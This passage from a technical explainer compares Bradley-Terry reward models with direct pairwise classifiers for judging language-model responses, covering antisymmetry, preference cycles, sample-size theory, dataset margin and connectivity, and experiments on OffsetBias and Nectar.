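At test time, a developer can run the judge in both orders and average. If $p(A,B)$ is the probability that the judge gives to the first response, the averaged probability for A is

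$$q(A,B) = \tfrac12\bigl(p(A,B) + 1 - p(B,A)\bigr).$$

In the example, the average is $(0.80+0.45)/2 = 0.625$, so A wins even though the two verdicts conflicted. Swapping the responses gives exactly 0.375, and two identical responses get exactly 0.5. Averaging requires running the judge twice for each pair. On an in-house test set, it raised the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' judge to 69.5%, from 68.3% and 68.4% for the separate orders. On prompts from a different source, averaging was no more accurate than the better single order.

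It is also possible to build antisymmetry into training. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) runs a joint model on both orders and puts the difference between the two outputs into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(S(A,B) - S(B,A)\bigr).$$

Swapping the responses now reverses the sign exactly. The paper reports better agreement with human labels than when a model scores each response alone. Despite the loss, this is a direct classifier because both outputs depend on both responses. The paper suggests scoring one response alone by replacing the other with an empty string.

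### The linear case

When the classifier is linear, training on both orders turns it into a Bradley-Terry judge. Let $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ be the embeddings of two responses. A logistic regression on the two embeddings side by side computes

$$s(A,B) = w_1\cdot\phi_A + w_2\cdot\phi_B + c,$$

and nothing in this formula forces it to treat the two positions alike.

Now put every pair in the training set in both orders. Write $\phi_+$ for the embedding of the preferred response and $\phi_-$ for that of the rejected one. The two copies of the pair add this to the loss:

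$$-\log\sigma(w_1\cdot\phi_+ + w_2\cdot\phi_- + c)\;-\;\log\sigma\bigl(-(w_1\cdot\phi_- + w_2\cdot\phi_+ + c)\bigr).$$

The total loss is the sum over all pairs, plus a penalty on large weights, $\lambda(\|w_1\|^2+\|w_2\|^2)$.

Replacing $w_1$ with $-w_2$, $w_2$ with $-w_1$, and $c$ with $-c$ swaps the first and second terms of the loss and leaves the penalty unchanged. Every setting of the weights therefore has a mirror image with the same loss.

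The penalised loss is also strictly convex, which means that it curves upward in every direction and can have only one lowest point. If the lowest point differed from its mirror image, there would be two. So they must coincide, which requires

$$w_2 = -w_1 \quad\text{and}\quad c = -c, \text{ so } c = 0.$$

Writing $w$ for $w_1$, the trained classifier is

$$s(A,B) = w\cdot\phi_A - w\cdot\phi_B.$$

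Each response has its own score, $w\cdot\phi$, and the classifier uses only the difference. With these weights, the two copies of a pair contribute equally, and the total loss becomes

$$2\Bigl(\sum_{\text{pairs}} -\log\sigma\bigl(w\cdot(\phi_+-\phi_-)\bigr) + \lambda\|w\|^2\Bigr).$$

This is twice the loss of a penalised Bradley-Terry regression, so both methods give the same $w$. If the software averages the loss over training examples instead of summing it, the Bradley-Terry regression needs twice the penalty to match.

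With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the classifier has 8,193 parameters and the Bradley-Terry regression has 4,096, but training on the swapped copies removes the extra freedom. Neither can therefore outperform the other in an experiment that uses the same embeddings, both orders and matching penalties. The same argument applies to BTL2, the regression on the difference between two separate evaluations. Sahoo and colleagues gave it a constant, which would be exactly zero if they added the swapped copies.

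The result depends on having both orders of every pair. If each pair appears once in a random order, the two sets of weights will be only roughly opposite and the constant only roughly zero. The result also depends on the penalty, because without it there may be several equally good solutions, or none with finite weights.

Gnecco (2016), in *Symmetric and antisymmetric properties of solutions to kernel-based machine learning problems*, proves that training a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) on both orders of each pair gives at least one optimal classifier whose verdict flips when the two items swap places. Gnecco also shows that using each pair once, with the constant term fixed at zero, gives the same weights. These classifiers can be nonlinear, so antisymmetry doesn't require a linear model. However, an antisymmetric classifier doesn't have to give each response its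 own score.

### What a joint classifier can represent

The linear classifier splits into two scores because it adds up separate contributions from A and B. A classifier that multiplies a feature of one response by a feature of the other can't generally be split this way. Suppose each response has two features, $a_1$ and $a_2$ for A and $b_1$ and $b_2$ for B, and the classifier computes

$$s(A,B) = a_1b_2 - a_2b_1.$$

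This is antisymmetric, since swapping A and B reverses its sign. Take three responses with features $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0,1)$ and $C=(-1,-1)$. Then

$$s(A,B)=1,\qquad s(B,C)=1,\qquad s(C,A)=1.$$

The classifier gives A a 73% chance of beating B, B a 73% chance of beating C, and C a 73% chance of beating A. A Bradley-Terry judge can't reproduce this cycle because its preferences are always transitive. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) criticises Bradley-Terry judges for this. Pahikkala and colleagues cite earlier work that used products of two items' features to learn preferences that aren't transitive.

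A Bradley-Terry judge can compute each score with an arbitrarily complex neural network, provided the network reads only one response at a time. A direct classifier can therefore be nonlinear and still be equivalent to a Bradley-Terry judge, but the equivalence fails when the two responses interact in its computation. A language model that reads both responses at once allows many such interactions, because its attention layers multiply numbers from different tokens, including tokens from different responses.

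Mahan and colleagues describe their objective as strictly more general than the Bradley-Terry one. It can represent more kinds of preferences, but it also allows errors that a Bradley-Terry judge cannot make. Averaging over both orders removes order effects but not cycles. The classifier in the example is already antisymmetric, so averaging would not change it.

### Classifying one response at a time

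The win/loss classifier, which Sun and colleagues proposed, reads only one response at a time. Each preference pair becomes two separate training examples. The preferred response gets the label "won", and the rejected response gets the label "lost". The classifier computes a number $f$ from the prompt and one response, and the loss for a pair in which A won is

$$-\log\sigma(f(A)) - \log\sigma(-f(B)).$$

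This has the same form as the PairRM loss, except that each number depends on only one response. After training, the logit $f$ serves as the response's score. Comparing these scores gives an antisymmetric and transitive ranking, as with a Bradley-Terry judge.

Sun and colleagues justify the method by bounding its error on a pair. The classifier ranks a pair correctly if it labels both responses correctly, and the chance that it mislabels at least one is no greater than the sum of the chances of mislabeling each. Reducing the error on each response therefore also limits the error on the pair. The method can use any standard classifier. Sun and colleagues used both decision trees and neural networks, and in their simulations the method often did better than a Bradley-Terry judge, especially when labels were noisy.

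The label "won" depends on the opponent, which the classifier never reads. The best it can do is to learn how often a response wins on average over the opponents it might meet:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \text{average over opponents } j \text{ of } \sigma(r_A - r_j).$$

Suppose half the opponents have a true score of $-1$ and the other half have a true score of 1. A response with a score of 1.2 beats the weaker ones 90% of the time and the stronger ones 55% of the time, so it wins 72.5% of its comparisons. A response with a score of 0.4 wins 57.8%. The logits of these win rates are 0.97 and 0.32, respectively.

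The order is correct, but the gap has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.65. The gap shrinks whenever opponents vary in quality. When $r_A$ rises slightly, the logit rises by that amount multiplied by a ratio, the average of $p(1-p)$ over opponents divided by $P(1-P)$. Here $p$ is the chance of beating one opponent and $P$ is the average chance. The ratio is at most 1, and equals 1 only if all opponents are equally good. The scores can therefore rank responses well but make the predicted probabilities for a pair too close to 1/2. Sun and colleagues prove a looser relation, that the logit is never lower than the Bradley-Terry score minus a constant.

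The logit has a meaningful zero, unlike a Bradley-Terry score. If the pairs for each prompt consist of two randomly sampled responses, a logit of 0 means the response has an even chance of being preferred to another response to the same prompt. Logits for different prompts, such as a tax question and a request for a poem, still aren't comparable, because each response is compared only with others to the same prompt.

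The method relies on responses facing similar opponents. If a dataset pairs strong responses with strong ones and weak responses with weak ones, a classifier trained on win/loss labels can rank a weaker response higher. For example, a response with a score of 1.2 wins 31% of the time if it is compared only with opponents that score 2, while a response with a score of 0.4 wins 80% of the time if its opponents all score $-1$. A Bradley-Terry judge can avoid this mistake because its loss depends on the opponent's score.

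## What theory says about assumptions and sample size

A Bradley-Terry judge accounts for the opponent's strength only through one particular formula. If people's preferences follow that formula, the judge has less to learn and should need fewer labels. If they don't, some of its errors will remain however much data it gets. A direct classifier can represent more kinds of preference, so it can avoid those errors, but it may need more data to do so.

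### Where the formula comes from

Sun and colleagues set out what a developer assumes about annotators when training a Bradley-Terry judge. Every response has a fixed utility $r$. Each annotator adds a personal bias $b$ to it and picks the response with the higher total. An annotator therefore prefers A when

$$r_A + b_A > r_B + b_B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad b_B - b_A < r_A - r_B.$$

Each annotator's choice is deterministic, so the randomness comes from which annotator sees the pair. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the probability that it falls below $r_A - r_B$ is exactly $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

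With three responses, the differences $b_A - b_B$, $b_B - b_C$ and $b_A - b_C$ are all logistic if each bias independently follows a Gumbel distribution, also called the double-exponential distribution, which links Thurstone's scheme to Bradley-Terry. The third difference is the sum of the first two. The sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic, but the first two differences aren't independent, since both contain $b_B$.

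Normally distributed biases give Thurstone's own model, which replaces $\sigma$ with the normal cumulative distribution. This model and the logistic one give similar probabilities for close pairs. With both on a similar scale, a gap of 0.8 gives A a 69% chance of winning under the logistic model and 68% under the normal one. They differ more for lopsided pairs. At a gap of 5, the worse response wins about once in 150 comparisons under the logistic model and once in 600 under the normal one.

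The more doubtful assumption is that the biases have the same distribution for every pair and are unrelated across responses. An annotator who likes short answers will favour all the short ones, so that annotator's biases are related. Some pairs are also harder to judge than others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes hard pairs whose responses are about equally good from those whose difference is difficult to notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. Labels can split nearly evenly on both kinds, and a Bradley-Terry judge treats both as a small gap in quality.

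Xing writes the log-odds that people choose A over B as

$$\ell_{AB} = \eta_{AB} + \beta_{AB}\,(R_A - R_B),$$

where $R$ is the score a person would give after careful thought, $\beta$ measures how much attention the pair gets, and $\eta$ covers habits such as favouring one position or format. If $\beta$ is the same for all pairs and $\eta$ is zero, inattention only shrinks the scores, and the Bradley-Terry model still fits. It also fits if $\eta$ is itself a difference between two numbers, one for each response. A general liking for short answers is an example. The fitted score then includes that liking along with quality, so a good fit doesn't prove that the scores measure what the developer cares about.

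### When preferences fit the model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of from a story about annotators. For a given prompt, let $P(A,B)$ be how often the dataset contains A as the preferred response and B as the rejected one. The share of comparisons that A wins is

$$\omega_{AB} = \frac{P(A,B)}{P(A,B)+P(B,A)}.$$

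They prove that a Bradley-Terry model can represent these shares if and only if every response has a positive strength $h$ such that

$$\frac{P(A,B)}{P(B,A)} = \frac{h(A)}{h(B)}$$

for all pairs in the data. The score is then $r = \log h$.

Xing gives an equivalent test that is easier to apply to a table of votes. Take the log-odds of each comparison and add them up around any loop of responses. The model fits exactly when every loop adds up to zero:

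$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0.$$

The Bradley-Terry model requires differences in score to add up, which is a stricter condition than transitivity. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, the preferences are transitive, but the sizes of the three majorities may still not fit the model.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees a fit. Suppose that for each prompt, a developer draws the preferred response from one source and the rejected response from another, independently. The Bradley-Terry model then holds, with

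$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the two sources produce response $y$. If a strong chatbot writes a certain response 6% of the time and a weak one writes it 2% of the time, its score is $\log 3 = 1.10$. A judge trained on such data learns to tell the two chatbots apart, which is useful only as far as their differences match what people like.

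The preferred and rejected responses are far from independent if someone makes the preferred one by editing the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating this as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit. It's a weak sign, because independence is sufficient for the model to fit but not necessary. For example, if a prompt has only two possible responses, the winner determines the loser, yet the model can fit any split of opinion between them with a single difference in score.

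### What training finds when the model is wrong

Nothing stops a developer from training a Bradley-Terry judge on preferences that break the rule. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the training loss then splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{constant} + \text{average over pairs of } \mathrm{KL}(\omega \,\|\, p).$$

Up to scaling, the constant is the loss of a judge that knew every $\omega$ exactly. It is above zero because people disagree. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from predicting $p$ when the true share is $\omega$:

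$$\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,p) = \omega\log\frac{\omega}{p} + (1-\omega)\log\frac{1-\omega}{1-p}.$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training finds the Bradley-Terry model with the lowest KL divergence from the real preferences, weighting each pair by how often the dataset compares it. A direct classifier trained with cross-entropy has the same loss, but it can choose the probability $p$ separately for each pair, so it can bring the KL divergence to zero.

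When each response can have any score, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts the same number of wins for each response as that response actually had. If the dataset compares all pairs equally often, the fit therefore ranks responses by their average win rate.

An option that most people prefer in every comparison can still have a lower average win rate than another option. In an example adapted from Xing, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. A's average win rate is 60%, while B's is 64%, the average of 40% against A and 88% against C. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the judge predicts that 53% of people prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A to B.

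This failure can occur without cyclic preferences, and there are none here. It only requires that one difference be much easier to see than the others. The outcome also depends on which pairs the dataset compares. If it rarely compared B with C, the Bradley-Terry judge would rank A first from the same preferences. In either case, a direct classifier with enough data would predict the majority preference correctly for all three pairs.

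### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and the dataset contains the three pairs equally often. Every response wins 70% of one comparison and 30% of the other, so all three have an average win rate of 50%. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair:

| | Best Bradley-Terry fit | Best direct classifier |
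|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability for the majority's choice | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Loss per pair | $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$ | $-0.7\log 0.7 - 0.3\log 0.3 = 0.611$ |
| Pairwise accuracy | 50% | 70% |

The difference in loss, 0.082, is the KL divergence between 0.70 and 0.50. More data cannot reduce it.

The 50% accuracy is due partly to the loss, not only to the use of scores. A judge that ranked A above B above C would match the majority on two of the three pairs and reach 56.7% accuracy, the most that any set of scores can achieve. The Bradley-Terry loss is still lowest when the scores are equal, because a ranking that gets two pairs right has a wider score gap on the third, which it gets wrong.

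Real preferences would mix some cycles with a lot of ordinary ranking. Pukdee and colleagues simulated this with 16 items. They took preferences that followed a Bradley-Terry model and added small cycles of three, balanced so that each item gained as many wins as it lost and the best-fitting scores stayed the same. With 131,072 training pairs, the judge's scores came close to these best-fitting scores with or without cycles. Its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points without cycles and 6.6 points with them. Balanced cycles therefore harm predictions for the pairs in the cycle, but they needn't distort the overall ranking.

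### How cyclic human preferences are

A group can have cyclic preferences even when each member is consistent. In the Condorcet paradox, a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no pair is tied, responses can be scored so that the majority always prefers the higher-scoring one if and only if there is no such cycle.

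They argue that cycles are common. When they randomly drew the shares of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also prove that, with at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The 6% figure is for random mixtures of opinion, and real opinions may be far from random. The theorem is only about whether at least one cycle exists, and one cycle among thousands of responses could affect very few pairs. It also assumes that labellers draw their rankings from the Plackett-Luce formula, under which the share of a whole population that prefers one response to another follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a finite panel, so they can appear even when a Bradley-Terry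 judge would be the right choice.

Xing measured cycles in actual votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. After removing ties and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots. Xing then split the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a remaining cyclic part. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size.

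Some of the cyclic share is noise, since votes that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly would still show small cycles by chance. Xing simulated such votes 2,000 times and found an average cyclic share of 2.5%. A share of 4.2% or more had a probability of only 0.008. The excess over chance was largest for coding questions.

So the cycles are probably real but small. The best set of scores lost 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 bits after correction for noise. The 70% cycle above would lose 0.119 bits, 35 to 90 times as much. A judge would lose about 0.0013 bits if its prediction for an evenly matched pair were off by 2 percentage points.

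Xing points out that the votes combine many prompts and voters, which can create cycles. Averaging might also hide cycles. The items here are whole chatbots, but a judge has to compare individual responses to the same prompt, where cycles could be more or less common.

Other work on cycles provides less evidence about people's preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a judge that can represent cycles, but its cyclic test data come from changing the criterion between comparisons, for instance from honesty to helpfulness. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) continues this work by separating the transitive part of preferences from the cyclic part. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested whether the preferences of language-model judges, not people, are transitive. A direct classifier can predict cycles, so it could also predict some that people don't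 have.

### How many comparisons a ranking needs

The classical result is that estimating the scores of a fixed list of $N$ items from randomly chosen comparisons requires at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons. Sun and colleagues report that the best known methods need on the order of $N(\log N)^3$.

Sorting gives an intuition for the logarithm. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain, so narrowing them to one takes at least 22 comparisons. For $N$ items, the same calculation gives roughly $N\log_2 N$ comparisons. Choosing pairs at random also introduces a logarithm, because it takes about $\frac12 N\ln N$ random comparisons before every item has probably appeared at least once.

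A chatbot leaderboard easily meets this requirement. For 130 chatbots, $N\ln N$ is about 630 and $N(\ln N)^3$ is about 15,000, and the leaderboard that Sun and colleagues cite had more than 1.7 million votes. A judge's training data falls far short. With 40,000 pairs and 80,000 different responses, $N\ln N$ is about 900,000, over 20 times the number of comparisons. These formulas leave out constant factors, so they only indicate the scale.

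The shortage is worse than it looks from the ratio. When each response appears in only one comparison, the data are 40,000 separate pairs, with nothing linking the responses in one pair to those in another. Collecting more pairs of this kind doesn't help, because every new comparison adds two new responses.

Shared embeddings avoid this problem. If the score is a weighted sum of 4,096 features, training has to estimate 4,096 weights instead of 80,000 scores, and the number of weights stays the same as the dataset grows. Suppose one feature reflects whether a response explains its reasoning. A label on two tax answers that differ in this respect changes the feature's weight, and so changes the scores of all other responses, including those to prompts outside the training data. The $N\log N$ bound no longer applies because the scores can't vary independently. However, this approach assumes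 that responses with similar embeddings should have similar scores.

### A convergence rate for neural networks

Sun and colleagues prove that this works for neural networks as well as for weighted sums. Their judge is a network that turns a $d$-dimensional embedding into a score, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on $n$ pairs. They measure its error by the average KL divergence from the true probabilities, with a cap $B$ on the logarithm so that one very confident mistake can't make the average infinite. For large $n$, the error is at most

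$$C\,B\,L\,\phi_n\log^2 n, \qquad \phi_n \propto n^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $C$ is a constant. Here $\beta$ describes how smooth the true score is as a function of the embedding, and has nothing to do with Xing's attention. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how rare near-unanimous preferences are, and $\alpha = 0$ allows any number of them. The theorem also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss.

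Since $\gamma$ is positive, the error bound eventually goes to zero. But $\gamma$ is tiny for real embeddings. With $\beta = 2$, $\alpha = 0$ and $d = 4{,}096$,

$$\gamma = \frac{2}{2+4096} \approx 0.0005.$$

With a million pairs, $n^{-\gamma}$ is 0.993, less than 1% below its value at $n = 1$. The factor $\log^2 n$ grows faster than $n^{-\gamma}$ shrinks, so even with a fixed number of layers, the bound keeps rising until $n$ reaches about $10^{1780}$. The theorem proves that a Bradley-Terry judge converges, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to collect 5,000 pairs or 500,000.

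Actual judges learn from thousands of pairs, so real preferences must be simpler than the worst case the theorem covers. If the score depended smoothly on only 10 numbers, and the judge could learn from those alone, $\gamma$ would be $2/12$. Halving $n^{-\gamma}$ would then take 64 times as much data, which is still a lot but might be obtainable.

Sun and colleagues note that a classifier that reads two embeddings side by side has $2d$ inputs, so the standard theory would give it a rate that depends on $2d$, instead of $d$ as for a Bradley-Terry judge. With 10 features per response, the classifier has 20 inputs and $\gamma = 2/22$, so halving $n^{-\gamma}$ would take 2,048 times as much data, compared with 64 times for a Bradley-Terry judge. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect a Bradley-Terry judge to need less data.

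However, both rates are upper limits on the error, so the method with the worse limit isn't necessarily the worse judge. For linear models, the disadvantage disappears if training includes both orders of each pair, since the classifier then becomes a Bradley-Terry judge. The theory also describes networks that learn from preference pairs alone, so the rate doesn't account for a language model already having some ability to compare responses before it is fine-tuned into a direct classifier.

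A small error in the preference probability $p$ can produce a large error in the score gap when $p$ is near 0 or 1, because the score error is roughly the probability error divided by $p(1-p)$. An error of 0.01 in $p$ corresponds to an error of about 0.05 in the score gap when $p = 0.69$, but about 1 when $p = 0.99$. Sun and colleagues conclude that developers who want accurate scores should compare responses that are fairly close in quality.

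### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues ask which properties of a dataset make a Bradley-Terry judge easier to train. They measure the judge's accuracy by how often it puts two test responses in the right order.

The margin is the true gap between the scores of two responses. A judge orders the pair correctly if its estimate of the gap is off by less than the gap itself, so an error of 0.2 can reverse the order when the true gap is 0.1 but not when it is 1.5. Small gaps also take more labels to detect. Telling which response is better with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 6 labels on that pair if the log-odds are 0.8, and more than 320 if they are 0.1, according to a bound by Xing.

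The other is connectivity, which describes how well the training pairs pin down the scores that matter at test time. Take any two scoring functions the judge could learn, and compare how much they disagree about gaps on the training pairs with how much they disagree on the test responses. Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can take:

$$\lambda = \min_{f,g}\ \frac{\text{average over training pairs of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2}{\text{variance of } f-g \text{ over test responses}},$$

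where $\Delta f$ is the gap that $f$ gives to a pair. If two functions agree on every training pair but disagree on the test responses, $\lambda$ is zero and the data can't show which is right. This is what happens with 40,000 separate pairs when every response has its own free score. For a weighted sum of features, $\lambda$ is zero only if some combination of features varies among the test responses but never between the two responses in a training pair.

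The accuracy bound combines the two. With high probability, and for any threshold $k$,

$$\text{accuracy} \ge \Pr(\text{true gap} \ge k) - \frac{D\cdot\text{complexity}}{k^2\lambda},$$

where $D$ is a constant and the complexity term grows with the flexibility of the judge and shrinks as the dataset grows. Suppose 90% of test pairs have a gap of at least 0.5, and $D\cdot\text{complexity}/\lambda$ is 0.025. The bound guarantees an accuracy of at least $0.9 - 0.025/0.25 = 80\%$. If connectivity were half as high, the guarantee would drop to 70%.

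These numbers are invented, and a developer could not easily replace them with real ones. The complexity term includes a factor that depends on the largest score the judge may give. This factor is about 10 if scores stay between $-1$ and 1, but about 22,000 if they range from $-5$ to 5. Like the convergence rate, the bound is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for choosing a sample size.

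Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors in simulations with 16 items. To change only the margin, they kept the order of the items but spaced their scores evenly, so that no two were very close. Even spacing made the judge much more accurate with small datasets, but it helped less as the number of pairs grew. To change connectivity, they varied how they drew the rejected responses. Connectivity was highest, at about 4, when they drew them almost evenly. It fell to 0.03 when nearly all the rejected responses were very bad and to 0.006 when nearly all were very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity wasn't enough to make it good. In a further test, choosing the rejected responses to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were large enough.

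They also trained judges on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, using a weighted sum of frozen embeddings from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They tested all four on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with new labels from a strong existing judge:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
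| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, a collection of online forum answers, produced a better judge than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF despite its smaller margins. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's higher connectivity, since the other two datasets concentrate on safety. UltraFeedback, which had the largest margins and fairly high connectivity, produced the best judge.

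The pattern fits the theory, but there are only four datasets, and they differ in much besides these two numbers. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF but slightly better accuracy. The connectivity estimate for UltraFeedback is also oddly low, at 0.0009, which is below the estimate for SHP. A dataset's connectivity to itself is 1 by definition, so the figure should be close to 1 if UltraFeedback's training and test pairs are alike. The estimates depend on the worst of 4,096 directions and use only 10,000 training pairs, which probably makes them very sensitive to chance.

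The advice to seek large margins and Sun and colleagues' advice to compare responses of similar quality serve different aims, though they seem to conflict. Wide gaps make it easier to get the order right, while close comparisons make it easier to estimate the size of the gap. The simulations also suggest that either extreme is bad for connectivity.

Another way to get wider gaps is to compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution, two responses to different prompts differ more on average than two responses to the same prompt. Under slightly broader assumptions, annotators who find wide gaps easier to judge will label more of these cross-prompt pairs correctly. Such comparisons would also give the scores a common zero across prompts. The proof assumes that people can compare a tax answer with a poem as reliably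 as two tax answers equally far apart in quality, which is doubtful.

### When the right order is enough

To pick the best of ten responses, a developer only needs a judge that ranks them in the right order. Adding 5 to every score, doubling every score or applying any other increasing function doesn't change the ranking. Sun and colleagues therefore propose that the main goal of training should be order consistency, which is the agreement between a judge's ranking and the annotators' labels. They treat the Bradley-Terry loss and the win/loss classifier as two ways to achieve it.

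A judge that agrees closely enough with the annotators can be proved to agree with the true ranking too. The proof assumes only that an annotator picks the truly better response with a probability that is at least one half and rises with the gap in quality. This assumption covers logistic noise, normal noise and many other kinds.

The theorem needs strong assumptions for a weak guarantee. With both tolerances set to 0.05, it guarantees that the judge orders 75% of pairs correctly, but only if the judge agrees with 99.75% of the labels and the annotators are right on at least 97.3% of every kind of pair. Under the same assumptions, adding the judge's rate of disagreement with the labels to the annotators' error rate gives a better guarantee, about 97%. No judge could reach 99.75% agreement on ordinary human preferences, because people disagree with each other on far more than 0.25% of pairs.

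When labels are noisy, the judge that agrees with the most labels still has the true order, as long as annotators are right more often than wrong on every pair. The exact shape of the noise doesn't matter. For example, if annotators are right 69% of the time on a pair, a judge that picks the better response agrees with 69% of the labels for that pair, and a judge that picks the worse one agrees with 31%.

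Ranking two responses correctly can also take less precision than estimating the probability that one is preferred. If the true gap between their scores is 0.8, that probability is 0.69, but any positive estimate of the gap ranks them correctly. A judge that estimates the gap at 0.2 or 3 is badly calibrated on that pair but loses no accuracy.

This only works if a true order exists, so it doesn't help with cycles. Some uses of a judge also need more than the order. Estimating how often one chatbot's answers would beat another's requires accurate probabilities. Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the scores too, because it maximises their average. Suppose one way of answering always scores 1, while another scores 0 half the time and 1.8 the other half. The averages are 1 and 0.9, so training favours the first. If the judge reported $e^r$ instead of the score $r$, it would rank every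 response the same way, but the averages would be 2.7 and 3.5, and training would favour the second.

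## Experiments with small regression models on a frozen judge

A regression on a frozen judge has at most a few thousand weights, while a language model has billions, so the regression should need fewer labels than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Sahoo and colleagues tested this by comparing SFT with their two regressions, BTL2 and BTL. BTL2 is a Bradley-Terry judge that scores each response from its own rationale, and BTL is a direct classifier that uses one rationale about both responses. BTL2 matched or beat SFT on one dataset and did worse on the other, and the number of labels doesn't explain the difference.

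### Two datasets without human labels

The test used two sets of preference pairs. OffsetBias pairs are designed to fool judges: the preferred response is sound, and the rejected one is fluent but contains a serious error, such as drifting off topic. In Nectar, GPT-4 ranked seven models' responses to each prompt, which gives 21 pairs per prompt.

The OffsetBias labels follow from how the creators made each pair, and GPT-4 assigned the Nectar labels, so neither dataset records human choices between responses. The results therefore measure how well a judge detects planted errors or predicts GPT-4's labels, and they may not carry over to human votes.

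To simulate a developer with few labels, Sahoo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of the available pairs (680 for OffsetBias and 8,390 for Nectar). They repeated this with 10 random samples, tested on 1,700 other pairs for OffsetBias and 21,000 for Nectar, and averaged the results. Every trained judge started from either Prometheus or the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With 680 pairs, BTL2 has about six weights for every label, so it relies heavily on the penalty on large weights.

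### Accuracy

The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent. "Separately" means the base judge scored one response at a time, as for BTL2, and "together" means it read both, as for BTL.

| Judge | OffsetBias, Prometheus | OffsetBias, Llama | Nectar, Prometheus | Nectar, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base judge, separately | 64.8 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| Base judge, together | 53.5 | 53.1 | 70.7 | 71.0 |
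| BTL | 60.5 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 69.4 |
| BTL2 | 78.3 | 80.0 | 71.1 | 63.5 |
| SFT | 78.8 | 72.3 | 75.1 | 77.0 |

On OffsetBias, BTL2 beats SFT by 7.7 points with Llama. With Prometheus, the 0.5-point gap between them is within the sampling error of about 1 point on 1,700 test pairs. Sahoo and colleagues write that BTL2 outperforms SFT on every metric on this dataset, but that is true only with Llama. On Nectar, SFT leads by 4.0 points with Prometheus and 13.5 with Llama.

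They also tested two judges without further training: the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and JudgeLM, a language model that its developers had already fine-tuned for judging.

| Judge | OffsetBias, separately | OffsetBias, together | Nectar, separately | Nectar, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2 | 68.0 | 64.0 | 78.4 |
| JudgeLM | 58.5 | 58.4 | 56.8 | 73.1 |

With a regression fitted on 680 labels, the small Llama matched a model almost nine times its size on OffsetBias. On Nectar, the large model was the most accurate judge, beating even SFT, when it read both responses together.

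BTL2 is more accurate than BTL in three of the four comparisons, but this seems to depend more on how the base judge reads the responses than on the choice between Bradley-Terry and direct classification. The untrained judges show much the same pattern. On OffsetBias, both small base judges and the 70-billion-parameter model do much better when they read the responses separately, and on Nectar all three do better when they read them together.

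Differences between the datasets may explain the reversal. The flawed responses in OffsetBias are superficially good, and earlier work that Sahoo and colleagues cite found that superficial qualities easily sway judges comparing two texts side by side. In Nectar, the labels come from GPT-4 ranking responses against each other, so a judge that also compares responses is doing a task more like the one that produced the labels.

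OffsetBias might also be easy for BTL2 because its preferred and rejected responses come from different processes, one meant to produce good answers and the other flawed ones. Pukdee and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry model fits data collected in a similar way, where the score measures which source a response came from. A regression on rationales could learn to recognise the flawed responses by some trait of the process that produced them, and ordinary bad answers would lack that trait.

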